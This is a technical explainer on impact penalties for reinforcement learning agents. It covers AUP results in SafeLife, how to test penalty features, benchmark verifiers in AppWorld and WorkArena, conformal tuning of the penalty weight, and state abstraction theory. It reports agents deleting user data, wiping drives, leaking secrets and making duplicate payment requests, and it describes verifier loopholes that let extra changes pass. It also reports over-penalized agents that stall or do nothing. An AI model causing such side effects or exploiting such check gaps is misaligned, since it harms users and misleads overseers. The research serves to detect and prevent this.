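| Build patterns near spawners | 100% | 39% of side effects, 111% of reward | 52% of side effects, same reward as AUP | Usually no reward |

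Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the easy building task, so AUP's results on the other three tasks are better evidence that the method generalizes. In the levels with spawners, AUP finished in 67% of the time plain PPO took, which left it less time to disturb anything. Episode length can't explain every result, because AUP took longer than plain PPO in the levels with more green cells. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh compared SafeLife's side effects with other measures for three types of agent, and found that the relationship was steady in some cases but not others.

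The random projection's result with spawners is uncertain, since Turner and colleagues also write that it did extremely poorly there. On the other tasks it did little to reduce side effects, possibly because a sum of thousands of pixels with positive weights mostly measures the brightness of the whole frame. The agent can brighten the frame by creating living cells almost anywhere, so losing a green pattern hardly affects its ability to do so. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder, because the listed λ was only 0.001 for the random projection, against a final value of 0.1 for AUP, and the two rewards had different units.

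The cell-by-cell penalty has the finest features of the four. It did well on side effects in levels without spawners because nothing there changes unless the agent causes it. Counting changed cells therefore comes close to measuring the hidden score. In levels with spawners, new yellow cells keep appearing, and the agent is penalized for them unless it removes them.

Wainwright and Eckersley had already found that, in removal levels with spawners, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the measured damage to yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, relative to the most the agent could have done. The agent was destroying new cells to bring the level closer to its starting state. In navigation levels, where the agent only had to reach an exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the share of levels it completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

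These failures come partly from the starting-state baseline. An inaction baseline would help only if it averaged over many random outcomes, as the side-effect score does. Comparing AUP with the cell-by-cell penalty therefore changes the baseline, the deviation measure and the features at once.

### Varying the number of latent values

Turner and colleagues tested four sizes of feature space ($Z$ = 1, 4, 16 and 64) in the easy building task. They combined these with four amounts of variety in the training levels (8, 16 or 32 levels, or a new level for every episode). In separate tests, they varied the number of auxiliary rewards (1, 2, 4 or 8) and the final value of λ (0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5). They averaged each result over the last 100 episodes and over five random seeds for each of three sets of levels.

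For most amounts of variety, side effects increased with $Z$, but even the worst AUP setting had fewer side effects than plain PPO at every amount. When every episode used a new level, $Z = 16$ greatly reduced side effects without reducing the task reward.

With a single latent value, the task reward fell as the number of levels increased. Turner and colleagues suspect that one number can't describe so many different levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy and the penalty less meaningful. If they are right, the best $Z$ depends on how varied the environment is.

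The differences between settings warrant some caution, because the same setting gave quite different results in the two experiments. AUP with $Z = 1$, eight levels and a final λ of 0.1 had 27.8% of plain PPO's side effects in the first comparison and just over half in the sweep. The two experiments used different averaging, and Turner and colleagues note that AUP's performance is sensitive to which random levels it trains on.

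The agent became more cautious at a final λ of 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher values, so the workable range for this task ends between 0.5 and 1, or a little below 0.5. Turner and colleagues tried no final λ below 0.1 and varied λ only for $Z = 1$, so the sweep doesn't show how wide the range is or whether it narrows as $Z$ grows. If a larger $Z$ increases the size of the penalty, a λ that works for $Z = 1$ could be too high for $Z = 64$.

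Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than using one, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues were surprised by this and did not explain it. They suspect that one reward was enough because, as in the gridworlds, the agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together.

### Separating extra detail from poor learning

Turner and colleagues gave every auxiliary reward the same 1 million steps of Q-learning, but rewards built from more latent values were harder to learn. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, pointed out that this makes it impossible to tell whether the higher $Z$ or the poorly learned Q-functions caused the extra side effects.

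Inaccurate Q-values raise the penalty of harmless actions relative to the no-op, whose penalty is always exactly 0. This happens because the penalty takes an absolute value, so an estimation error in either direction adds to the penalty of a harmless action. Suppose that a harmful action changes the true auxiliary value by 1 and a harmless one doesn't change it. If the estimated differences have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the average penalty is about 1.8 for the harmful action and 1.6 for the harmless one. The harm then adds only about 0.2 to the penalty instead of 1, even though the features haven't changed.

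With exact Q-values, there is less reason to expect a larger $Z$ to weaken the penalty. Suppose the agent can set each latent value anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and a harm permanently fixes one at 0. The auxiliary value then falls by that latent value's weight divided by $1-\gamma$. A single latent value has no random weight, so its weight is effectively 1 and the loss at a discount factor of 0.97 is about 33. With several latent values, the average weight is 1/2, so the average loss is about 17, whether $Z$ is 4 or 64. The sweep kept λ the same, so this halving could explain part of the gap between one latent value and several, but not a further rise in side effects between 4 and 64. A separate random reward for every state becomes less sensitive to harm as states get finer, but under the assumptions above, no other latent value can substitute for the lost one.

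This calculation favors poor learning as the explanation, but only weakly. Real latent values depend on each other, and one green pattern may have only a slight effect on several of them. A better test would vary the detail and the quality of the Q-values separately. The cases that matter most are these:

| Latent values | Quality of the Q-values | Side effects if extra detail is the cause | Side effects if poor learning is the cause |
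|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Few | Few |
| 1 | Made as poor as for 64 | Few | Many |
| 64 | Poor, as after 1 million steps | Many | Many |
| 64 | Made as good as for 1 | Many | Few |

To match the Q-networks' quality, an experimenter would train each one until it reached a target error instead of for a fixed number of steps. To measure the error, the experimenter could run the game twice from a saved state, once after an action and once after a no-op, and let the auxiliary agent play on each time. The difference in the reward it collects could then be compared with the difference the Q-network predicted. For the second row, the experimenter would stop training a Q-network early or add errors to it. In levels small enough to list every state, the experimenter could calculate exact Q-values instead of learning them.

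The experiment would also have to rule out the change in the size of the penalty as an explanation for any difference between conditions. The experimenter could rescale every auxiliary reward to the same standard deviation and try several values of λ for each condition. All the Q-networks should receive the same inputs. A further set of runs could then give the Q-network only the latent values, to find out how much of AUP's success with one latent value depended on the fuller input.

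The experiment would need a manageable amount of compute. Testing four conditions at four values of λ, with 15 runs per combination, would take 240 runs. An AUP run took about 8 GPU-hours in 2020, so at that rate the experiment would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, plus extra time to train the harder Q-functions properly.

### Later work

Later researchers have extended parts of this work, but the 2020 sweep seems to be the only direct test of how latent dimension affects an impact penalty. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reprints the SafeLife results and still lists the success of one-dimensional encodings as an open question. The programmer udeepam implemented the method for another set of games in *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, but published no results.

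The most relevant extension is a set of undated student slides by Saxena and Crowley. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments* takes its auxiliary rewards from a randomly initialized network instead of an autoencoder, and trains one shared network to predict the Q-values for the task and all the auxiliary rewards. With 1, 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards, the lowest valid side-effect scores were 2.861, 2.806, 2 and 2, while an agent without a penalty reached 5.165. Unlike in the 2020 sweep, extra rewards did not make the results worse. Sharing a network may have made them easier to learn, but the evidence is weak because these are each agent's best scores rather than averages.

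*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) avoids auxiliary rewards altogether. It trains a separate safety agent only to avoid side effects, using a signal that SafeLife provides at every step, and penalizes the main agent when the two agents' action probabilities differ. A safety agent trained on one task could guide agents on other tasks without more training, and the results held up on 100 levels that the agents had not trained on. The designer no longer has to choose $Z$, but does need a working measure of side effects to train the safety agent.

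What the encoder learns to keep may matter as much as how many latent values it has. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct frames, so it prioritizes whatever affects many pixels. A small vase could be missing from the latent values even when $Z$ is fairly large, while a change in lighting takes up several of them. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes a related problem in models that compress observations to predict the future. Two situations can have similar latent values even though the agent can't get from one to the other in the time available. Training the model to judge which states the agent can reach within a limited number of actions made it more useful for planning.

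The same change might help an impact penalty, because the main difference between a broken vase and an intact one is that the agent can no longer reach some states. Nobody appears to have tried it in AUP. The training data would also need to include examples of things breaking, because a model that has only seen intact vases cannot learn that breaking one is permanent.

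## Testing for paralysis and for missed harm

Designers can test a set of features before training an agent with it. They need actions that people have already judged harmless or harmful, and a way to calculate the penalty for each. Software agents are convenient to test because a designer can save an application's data, run the agent, compare the data before and after, and restore the original.

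### The procedure

1. Collect routine actions that people judge harmless. Include everything the agent does in a normal run, such as opening files and saving drafts.
2. Collect actions that people judge harmful, from incident reports and from tests that provoke mistakes.
3. Calculate the penalty for each action before multiplying by λ. Do this at the end of an ordinary run as well as at the start, because earlier changes can shrink the penalty for a later harm.
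4. Compare the penalties of the two groups. Look at the smallest penalty for a harm as well as the average.
5. Estimate the workable range of λ.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with finer and coarser features.

Step 5 extends the earlier formula for the workable range to several tasks and harms. With $v_i$ and $p_i$ for the value and safe-route penalty of task $i$, and $g_j$ and $q_j$ for the gain and extra penalty of harm $j$, a single λ works for all of them if

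$$\max_j \frac{g_j}{q_j} < \lambda < \min_i \frac{v_i}{p_i}$$

Incident reports can reveal harms that the designer would not have thought of. In the cases that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected, agents overwrote source files with placeholder text, emptied files and wiped entire drives. Another 17% of the cases involved leaked secrets, such as passwords and keys. Leaks need a different kind of feature, because an agent can send a key to a stranger without changing any file.

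The designer should also vary the data the agent starts with. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tests four kinds of trap in each of four data structures, because the same instruction can be safe or risky depending on the data. For example, sending a message to "Anna" is routine if the address book has one Anna, but if it has two, the agent would be guessing which one to message.

A small test can easily miss a gap in the features. If the features register all 30 harms in a random sample, they could still be missing almost 10% of all harms, at the usual 95% confidence level. Designers should also set some harms aside for the final test and not use them when choosing the features. Otherwise they may only learn that the features cover the harms they already had in mind.

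### An invented example

Suppose an agent has to correct one customer's phone number in a company database. The penalty is the number of changes that the features record, and a deleted row counts as one change. The coarse features record only how many rows each table has. The medium features record the contents of every row except timestamps. The fine features also record when someone last viewed or edited each row.

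The agent gains 1 by correcting the number and would gain 0.1 from each harm, since each would save it some work. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | People's judgment | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 100 customer records to find the right one | Harmless | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Correct the phone number | Harmless | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Overwrite four details of another customer | Harmful | 0 | 4 | 5 |
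| Delete five of another customer's orders | Harmful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Workable λ** | | None | 0.025 to 1 | None |

Only the medium features separate the harms from the harmless actions. With the coarse features, overwriting the other customer's details has no penalty, so no value of λ can prevent it. The average coarse penalty is 2.5 for the harms and 0 for the harmless actions, so comparing averages would have hidden this problem.

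With the fine features, a safe run has a penalty of 102, almost all of it for opening records. λ would have to be above 0.02 to deter the harms and below 0.0098 to make the task worth doing.

### How each failure shows

Over-penalizing often makes an agent do nothing, but the agent may instead stay busy with actions that carry little or no penalty. A robot might wander until time runs out, and a software agent might keep reading files without changing any. Long episodes with little task reward are a warning sign of this.

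To check whether the penalty is causing the paralysis, the designer can set λ to 0 in a copy of the environment where damage doesn't matter. If the agent then completes the task, it was capable of the task and the penalty was stopping it. The designer can then try values of λ inside the estimated workable range. If there is no such range, or if the agent starts causing harm as soon as λ is low enough for it to do the task, the designer should change the features.

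Under-counting is harder to notice because an agent that damages something the features don't record gets good task scores and small penalties, just as a careful agent would.

A separate harm score can reveal this damage, but not if the designer computes it from the same features as the penalty. If a harm changes the world from $s$ to $s'$ but leaves those features unchanged, any score computed from them alone is also unchanged.

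Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. Some reactions release harmless oxygen and others release toxic chemicals. The AI may choose a reaction with less waste even if most of that waste is toxic. Lowering λ doesn't solve this, and raising it far enough shuts the plant down. If the safety report also lists only total mass, the toxic reaction will look safer.

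The harm score therefore needs information that the penalty doesn't use. For a software agent, this could come from a complete copy of the database or from a person who inspects the results.

### Choosing which stored changes count

Tests of software agents often compare an application's data before and after a run. The designer still has to decide which changes to tables and fields count, and a feature that seems sensible can miss most of the harm.

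*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied what agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, did after a block of code failed partway through and left some of its changes in place. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's attempt to recover did harm that remained at the end of the run. A rule that searched for repeated calls to the app found 75% of the duplicated effects but only 41% of all the harm, because agents also deleted user data and made new mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product.

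Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the programs that decide whether an agent has succeeded. WorkArena is a benchmark of browser tasks on ServiceNow, a business software platform. Abrich took correct runs and edited them by hand to leave out work, enter a wrong value or make a change nobody had requested. Each edited run started from fresh data. A separate check of the stored data confirmed that the unrequested changes had occurred.

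Neither benchmark passed a run in which missing or incorrect work had left the wrong result. AppWorld rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. WorkArena rejected 84 of 93, and in the nine it passed, the omitted field already had the right value by default. The confirmed mistakes that the benchmarks passed were all extra changes.

One AppWorld task is to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The tests match each new request to an expected one by its receiver, so they don't count a second request to the same person as an extra. Another task is to add songs to a queue, and the tests compare the queues as sets, which ignore repeats. In both cases, the tests put one copy and two copies in the same cell.

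Counting every repeated call would create the opposite problem, because the penalty would include calls that probably changed nothing. In 33 of the 48 AppWorld runs in which Abrich repeated the last call, the repeat, such as liking a song a second time, added no writes to the database.

WorkArena's feature for extra changes is a flag that a script in the web page sets when the agent changes a field the task doesn't mention. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the final check. Checking the flag after every field helps, but the script seems to register a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. An agent that fills in an extra text field just before submitting therefore still passes.

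*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies a stricter rule to 224 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It compares the whole database before and after each run. Every change must match one that the task expects or involve only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. Any other change reduces the score for that task to zero.

| Check | What it ignores | Damage it missed | Correct runs it rejected |
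|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld's original tests | Extra copies, in 2 of 16 task templates | 6 of 15 repeats that added data | None of 48 |
| The same 2 templates with an added count | Whether music is playing, in the song task | None of 6 duplicates, but 1 unrequested start of playback | None of 6 |
| WorkArena's form check, once after submission | In most cases, any field the task doesn't mention | All 36 extra fields | None of 57 |
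| WorkArena's form check, after every field | Text and reference fields filled in last | 8 of 24 extra fields | None of 12 |
| WorkArena's form check with the flag stored outside the page | Changes outside the form | None of 12 extra fields | None of 12 |
| Agent-Diff | Listed fields, notifications, analytics and caches | Not reported | Not reported |

The added count requires the agent to create exactly as many new payment requests or songs as the user wanted. It also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of these runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, so fixing a test to catch one kind of damage can leave another undetected.

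Abrich wrote the edits after reading the code of the checks, so the numbers don't measure how often real agents cause such damage. But agents do sometimes repeat payment requests without any edits. In AppWorld's published results, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same request twice. All 29 failed, though 20 of them only because of other mistakes. Three published training methods use the dinner task and base their rewards on its tests, so they would give a run with a duplicate request the same reward as a correct one.

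The nine models that Pysklo and colleagues tested scored between 38 and 88 out of 100. These scores don't distinguish runs with extra changes from runs that left work undone, so they don't show how much damage the strict rule caught or whether it rejected any correct runs. The test also compares only the start and end of a run, so an agent that edits a meeting three times before getting it right could send every guest three notifications and still pass.

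Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, count an unapproved notification as a possible harm. Before letting an agent continue, their system, EffectMatch, compares the agent's lasting changes with what the application approved. In 80 test cases where one step passed its result to another, EffectMatch let the work continue after accurate results and blocked it after invalid ones.

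Strict checks can therefore accept correct runs, at least in small tests. The main risk is that they will reject a valid solution their designers didn't expect, such as one that creates a temporary folder. Most of the correct runs in Abrich's tests followed the benchmarks' own solutions, so they provide little evidence about this risk. A designer who wants to use a strict comparison as an impact penalty should test it on several ways of doing each task.

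### Adjusting λ from observed losses

A value of λ that works in testing may be wrong after deployment, when the agent meets new situations. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a rule for adjusting such a setting during use. After each step, someone measures a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm. The designer chooses a target α for the average loss. If a larger λ makes the agent more cautious, the rule is

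$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where η controls the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a step without a loss lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless steps to cancel the effect of one harmful step.

Adding up the adjustments over $T$ steps shows how the rule controls the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta T}$$

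The average can stay above α only if λ keeps rising. If some value of λ is high enough to keep losses down to the target, λ will stop rising soon after reaching that value, and the last term will shrink toward zero. The result holds even if the situations the agent meets change unpredictably. But Lekeufack and colleagues point out that a safe value doesn't always exist, and that designers need to know the domain to establish that one does. Overman and Bayati apply this method to an AUP-style penalty without a scale term.

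Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a crowded area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The parameter λ controlled how strongly the robot avoided people, and the target distance was 2 meters. With λ at 0, the robot arrived in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone. With λ fixed at a very cautious value, it never arrived.

When the rule adjusted λ, the robot arrived in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision for three of the four values of η. With the smallest η, λ changed too slowly and the robot hit someone. The rule controls only the average, so the robot still came within 1.1 to 1.3 meters of a person in the runs without collisions, and the rule offers little protection against rare disasters.

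The rule can't compensate for features that leave no workable range for λ. In the customer database, the coarse features give no penalty for overwriting another customer's details, so raising λ would never stop the agent from doing so.

With the fine features, the agent works only when λ is below about 0.01, and it then always takes a harmful shortcut. Each loss raises λ until the agent stops working, and then λ falls slowly until the agent starts again and causes another loss. If each harmful run has a loss of 1 and the target is 5%, the agent eventually does nothing in about 19 of every 20 runs and causes harm in the other one. The average loss meets the target, but the agent never does the task safely. If the target is 0, λ never falls, so the agent eventually stops working permanently.

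The rule also depends on detecting the losses. If it relied on AppWorld's original tests to detect them, a duplicate payment request would count as a harmless step and λ would fall.

Designers who can simulate many runs can use another version of the method to choose λ before deployment. They take the lowest λ at which the average loss over $n$ test runs is no more than

$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

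If each run has a loss of 0 or 1 and the target is 5%, a λ qualifies with at most 4 harmful runs out of 100, or none out of 19. With fewer than 19 runs, no λ qualifies. With the chosen λ, the expected loss on the next run is at most 5%, as long as that run comes from the same mix of situations as the test runs and raising λ never increases the loss. An agent that does nothing can also qualify, so the designer has to check separately that the agent still completes its tasks.

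## Whether the right level of detail can be derived from a principle

Testing can show that a set of features fails, but a principle that gave the right features in advance would save much of that testing. Reinforcement learning theory offers several candidates. None can determine the right features from the agent and its environment alone, because two people can want different things in the same environment. But some can turn a short statement of what people value into a longer list of features.

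### Two owners, one kind of room

Suppose two identical robots have to cross two identical rooms, each with a vase and a polished floor. Alice, who owns one room, cares only about the vase, while Ben, who owns the other, cares only about the floor. A rule that derives features from the physics of the room and the abilities of the robot gives both robots the same features, because its inputs are the same. If the features record only the vase, damage to the floor doesn't change them, so Ben's robot can ruin his floor without a penalty. If they record only the floor, the penalty doesn't protect Alice's vase. If they record both, each robot is penalized for changes that its owner doesn't mind.

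The same argument shows that, in a world with more than one state, every abstraction fails for some possible owner. If the abstraction puts two states $s$ and $s'$ in one cell, an owner could consider $s'$ a disaster and value all other states equally. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ would then do as much harm as any action can, but a penalty that compares cells would be zero. If the abstraction separates $s$ and $s'$, an owner could be indifferent between them, and the penalty for moving from one to the other would serve no purpose.

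A penalty on attainable value can partly avoid this problem. It can detect a harmful move inside a cell, but only if the harm affects the agent's ability to reach some other cell, as when the crate blocked the door to the charging bay.

The argument also covers every conceivable set of preferences, but real people's preferences vary much less. Hardly anyone minds where particular air molecules are. A wasted penalty also doesn't always make the method fail. Under relative reachability, a robot whose features record the vase and one unavoidable scuff still has a workable λ between 0.4 and 2. Some features may therefore suit nearly everybody well enough, even though none can suit everybody.

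### Merging states that are worth the same

Suppose the designer knows the *true reward*, meaning whatever the people affected actually value. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most true reward that the agent could still obtain from state $s$. The designer can then merge states only if they are worth nearly the same:

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; |V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le \varepsilon$$

By definition, a move inside a cell now loses at most ε, and so does a long series of moves that ends in the same cell.

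Dividing the range of values into bins of width ε defines the cells. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, 20 bins are enough, however many states there are. Comparing states in pairs wouldn't define the cells, because a state worth 0.04 is close enough to merge with one worth 0 or one worth 0.08, but those two are too far apart to merge with each other.

This criterion handles scuffs well. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1 and each scuff subtracts 0.001. If the range of values is divided into cells of width 0.05, starting from 1 and going down, all rooms with an intact vase and up to about 50 scuffs share a cell. Breaking the vase moves the room down 20 cells, and so do a thousand scuffs, without a separate feature for the total number of scuffs. The penalty should depend on how far the value falls, because otherwise a single scuff that moves the room into the next cell would count as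 much as breaking the vase.

The weakness is that the designer has to know the true reward. A designer who knew it could give it to the agent directly and would not need an impact penalty.

$V^*$ measures what the agent could still achieve, which may differ from what it will do. If the robot puts a vase on a moving belt and could still take it off in time, $V^*$ hardly changes, even though a robot whose task reward ignores vases has no reason to take it off. Simulating several steps of inaction would catch this case.

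### Covering several possible owners

A designer who isn't sure of the true reward could write down a set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$ and merge two states only if they are worth nearly the same under all of them:

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; |V_r(s) - V_r(s')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}$$

If the true reward is in the set, a move inside a cell still loses at most ε. But adding candidates can split cells and never merges them. If each candidate alone needs 20 cells, three together can need up to 8,000.

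With every possible reward in the set, no two states can share a cell. To prove this, take any two states $s$ and $s'$, and let $r$ pay 1 in $s$ and nothing anywhere else. An agent in $s$ collects at least 1. An agent in $s'$ has to get to $s$ first, which takes at least one step, so everything it collects is worth less by a factor of at least γ. Therefore

$$V_r(s) - V_r(s') \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,V_r(s) \;\ge\; 1-\gamma$$

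If the reward pays a large enough amount instead of 1, this gap exceeds any ε.

The result changes if all rewards have to lie between 0 and 1 and ε is fairly large. Turner and colleagues' limit on reversible actions then applies to every reward at once. At a discount factor of 0.97, the limit is 8.8 for states within ten steps of each other, compared with up to 33 for a permanent change. With ε = 10, all the settings of ten lamps can share a cell, but a scuffed floor and a broken vase each need a new one. The designer can therefore leave out the lamps without using any information about what anyone values. This is about as far as a value-neutral principle can go, since it can distinguish reversible changes from permanent ones but not a scuff from a broken vase.

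A set of candidate rewards also has to contain the true reward itself, not just its components. Suppose the owner cares equally about a vase that is about to fall off a belt and a spill that is about to stain the floor. The robot has enough charge to deal with both, but it takes a detour that leaves enough for only one. Under a reward for the vase alone or the floor alone, nothing has been lost, because the robot can still save either one. But it can no longer save both, so half of what the owner cares about will be lost. AUP misses this loss too if its auxiliary rewards cover vases and floors only separately.

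How the penalty combines the candidates also matters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses Q-functions that estimate the value of states in various imagined situations. Its penalty is the average loss across these Q-functions, compared with doing nothing for one step. Averaging dilutes a harm that appears in only one Q-function, so a designer who wants the guarantee above should use the largest loss instead, though this makes the agent more cautious.

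Preparing for every reward also takes more experience. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study agents that explore an unfamiliar environment while an adversary chooses each new goal after seeing the agent's data. They measure how far each agent falls short of one that already knows the environment and acts perfectly. In some environments with $S$ states, even the best agent's shortfall is about $S^{1/4}$ times as large as with a fixed goal, which is 10 times for 10,000 states. The theorem concerns task reward rather than harm, but an agent that has to learn attainable values for a very wide set of rewards would probably be at a similar disadvantage.

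### What bisimulation guarantees

Bisimulation has a firmer mathematical basis than most ways of choosing features. It merges states only if every action leads to the same rewards and the same probabilities of reaching each group of merged states. The exact version dates back at least to the 1990s, and *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies it alongside other kinds of abstraction. Exact bisimulation is of little use in environments where no two situations are exactly alike, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies versions that also merge similar states.

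Kandemir and Çelikok give a bound on what such merging can cost. Let $\eta_R$ be the largest difference in immediate reward between two merged states for the same action. Let $\eta_P$ be the largest total difference in their probabilities of leading to each cell. If an episode lasts $H$ steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the best value attainable in the simplified model differs from the best value attainable in the real environment by at most

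$$\epsilon_{\text{rep}} = H\eta_R + \tfrac{1}{2}H^2\eta_P$$

With $H = 20$, $\eta_R = 0.001$ and $\eta_P = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.04 out of a possible 20. With $H = 200$ it is 2.2 out of 200. Small errors in the probabilities matter more in long episodes because they accumulate and affect all the reward that follows.

The bound covers only the reward the designer used to form the cells. For a robot that has already passed the vase, merging the states with a whole and a broken vase gives $\eta_R = \eta_P = 0$, so the bound on lost task reward is zero even when the owner has lost a vase. If the designer used the true reward instead, two merged states could differ in true value by at most $2\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$, because each is within $\epsilon_{\text{rep}}$ of the value of their shared cell, but the designer would then need the true reward again.

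Without the reward, requiring that merged states lead to the same cells with the same probabilities doesn't set a useful level of detail. A single cell containing every state meets the requirement, because every action leads from that cell back to itself with probability 1.

*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) describes the same problem in causal models. A simplified model is consistent with a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening. In the paper's example, one laboratory has a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer, and another has a simple model of smoking and general health. Moving from the detailed model to the simple one gives an inconsistency of about 0.385, while moving to a model with no content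 gives zero.

A designer can avoid this problem by specifying at the start a few states that must be kept distinct. Suppose the only required distinction is between an intact vase and a broken one. A vase at the edge of a table and one at the center are both intact, but a bump breaks only the one at the edge, so bisimulation has to separate them. It also has to record where the robot is, since the robot can bump the table only from nearby. Bisimulation thus starts from the designer's one distinction and adds other features that affect it.

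Skipping this step would leave the penalty poorly defined. If the cell "vase intact" contains both positions, the chance that a bump breaks the vase depends on how often the vase is at the edge. Vereecken and colleagues show that the same simplification can then give many different models, depending on the weight of each merged state.

Vereecken and colleagues also build abstractions from a designer's list. They start with *outcomes*, which are observations that matter for reward but don't belong to any one task, and keep the information needed to predict them. They want agents to reuse skills, such as unlocking doors of any color. They don't discuss impact penalties, but a list of outcomes such as "something breaks" or "someone gets hurt" could serve the same purpose as the distinction between the intact vase and the broken one.

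Features found this way are good inputs for predicting harm, but the penalty should not penalize changes in all of them. For example, the robot's position is now a feature, but walking toward the table changes it without harming anyone. This isn't a problem with undiscounted relative reachability, since the robot can walk back. Under other measures, the penalty should depend only on the original distinction. Some tolerance is also necessary in a chaotic world, because almost any detail slightly affects the chance that the vase breaks.

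### Compression needs a measure of error

Another approach is to use as few cells as possible while keeping the error below a limit $D$:

$$\min_{\phi} \; |\Phi| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d(s, \phi(s))\big] \le D$$

Here $|\Phi|$ is the number of cells, and $d$ measures how badly a cell represents a state it contains. The result depends mostly on $d$, so the formula is less neutral than it looks.

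Suppose a camera image has 10,000 pixels. The vase takes up 100 of them, and turning the lights on or off changes all 10,000. The vase is equally likely to be intact or broken, the lights are equally likely to be on or off, and the designer is limited to two cells. If $d$ counts incorrect pixels and each cell has one representative image, sorting by the lights gives an average error of 50 pixels, while sorting by the vase gives an average error of 5,000. Compression therefore preserves the state of the lights and discards that of the vase. The choice is reversed if $d$ measures lost value to the owner.

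*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* presents a version that trades compression against the value of the agent's policy, where a parameter β sets how much lost value counts. Some of the underlying work concerns apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from a demonstrator. A careful demonstrator could supply some of the missing information about values. If people walk around vases and sweep up broken ones, an abstraction that reproduces their behavior has to record where the vase is and whether it is broken. But the abstraction can leave out whether the vase is broken if people act the same either way, even if they care about the difference.

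Zennaro and colleagues add a measure of information loss, based on how well the simple model's results can reproduce the detailed model's, so an empty model no longer looks ideal. But their framework contains four measures suited to different uses, and different abstractions can score best on different measures, so a designer still has to say what the simplified model is for.

Letting the agent learn the abstraction from its own data doesn't remove the need for an outside standard. Kandemir and Çelikok prove two results about agents that do this:

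- If the agent scores each abstraction by how well it predicts its own cells, it can settle on one that is too coarse. An abstraction that merges states with different best actions may predict its own cells very well, so the data never reveal the mistake.
- If the agent learns by predicting raw observations, it can prefer a worse action simply because the action produces many different observations.

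In both cases, some environments make the agent lose reward in proportion to the number of episodes, although for raw observations the proof requires at least about twice as many states as episodes. They find that predicting value works better because it holds every candidate abstraction to the same standard. For an impact penalty, this again raises the question of whose value the agent should predict.

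### Getting the missing information from people

The arrangement of a room contains information about its owner, and in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed a way to use such information. As Lindner and colleagues describe the method, it infers which parts of an environment people care about by assuming that they have already arranged that environment to suit themselves.

For example, suppose the owner has walked past the vase 50 times. On each trip, an owner who didn't care about the vase would have had a 5% chance of breaking it, and an owner who did care would have had a 0.1% chance. The chance that the vase is still intact is then about 8% for the indifferent owner and 95% for the careful one. If both kinds of owner were equally likely to begin with, the intact vase raises the probability that the owner cares to about 93%. A floor with 200 scuffs, however, suggests that nobody is trying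 to avoid scuffs. The starting state therefore separates the two kinds of permanent change, which the value-neutral principle does not distinguish.

This evidence is weaker for things that people rarely touch. A vase on a high shelf would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it. The method also needs a model of how people have behaved in the room and a description of the room that includes the vase.

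Asking people directly is more reliable, but they have limited patience. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides features into free ones that the agent may change, locked ones that it must not change, and unknown ones. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, so it can cause harm only through a feature missing from the description or a mistaken permission.

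The agent decides what to ask about by first planning its best route as if it could change every unknown feature. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the fastest route dirties a carpet, so the carpet goes on the list of possible questions. The robot then plans again without changing the carpet and finds a route that moves a box and opens a door, which are also added. Another round adds a second box. A third box and another door are never added, because no best route would change them. A shortcut in the algorithm avoids planning for 11 of the 16 combinations of the four listed features.

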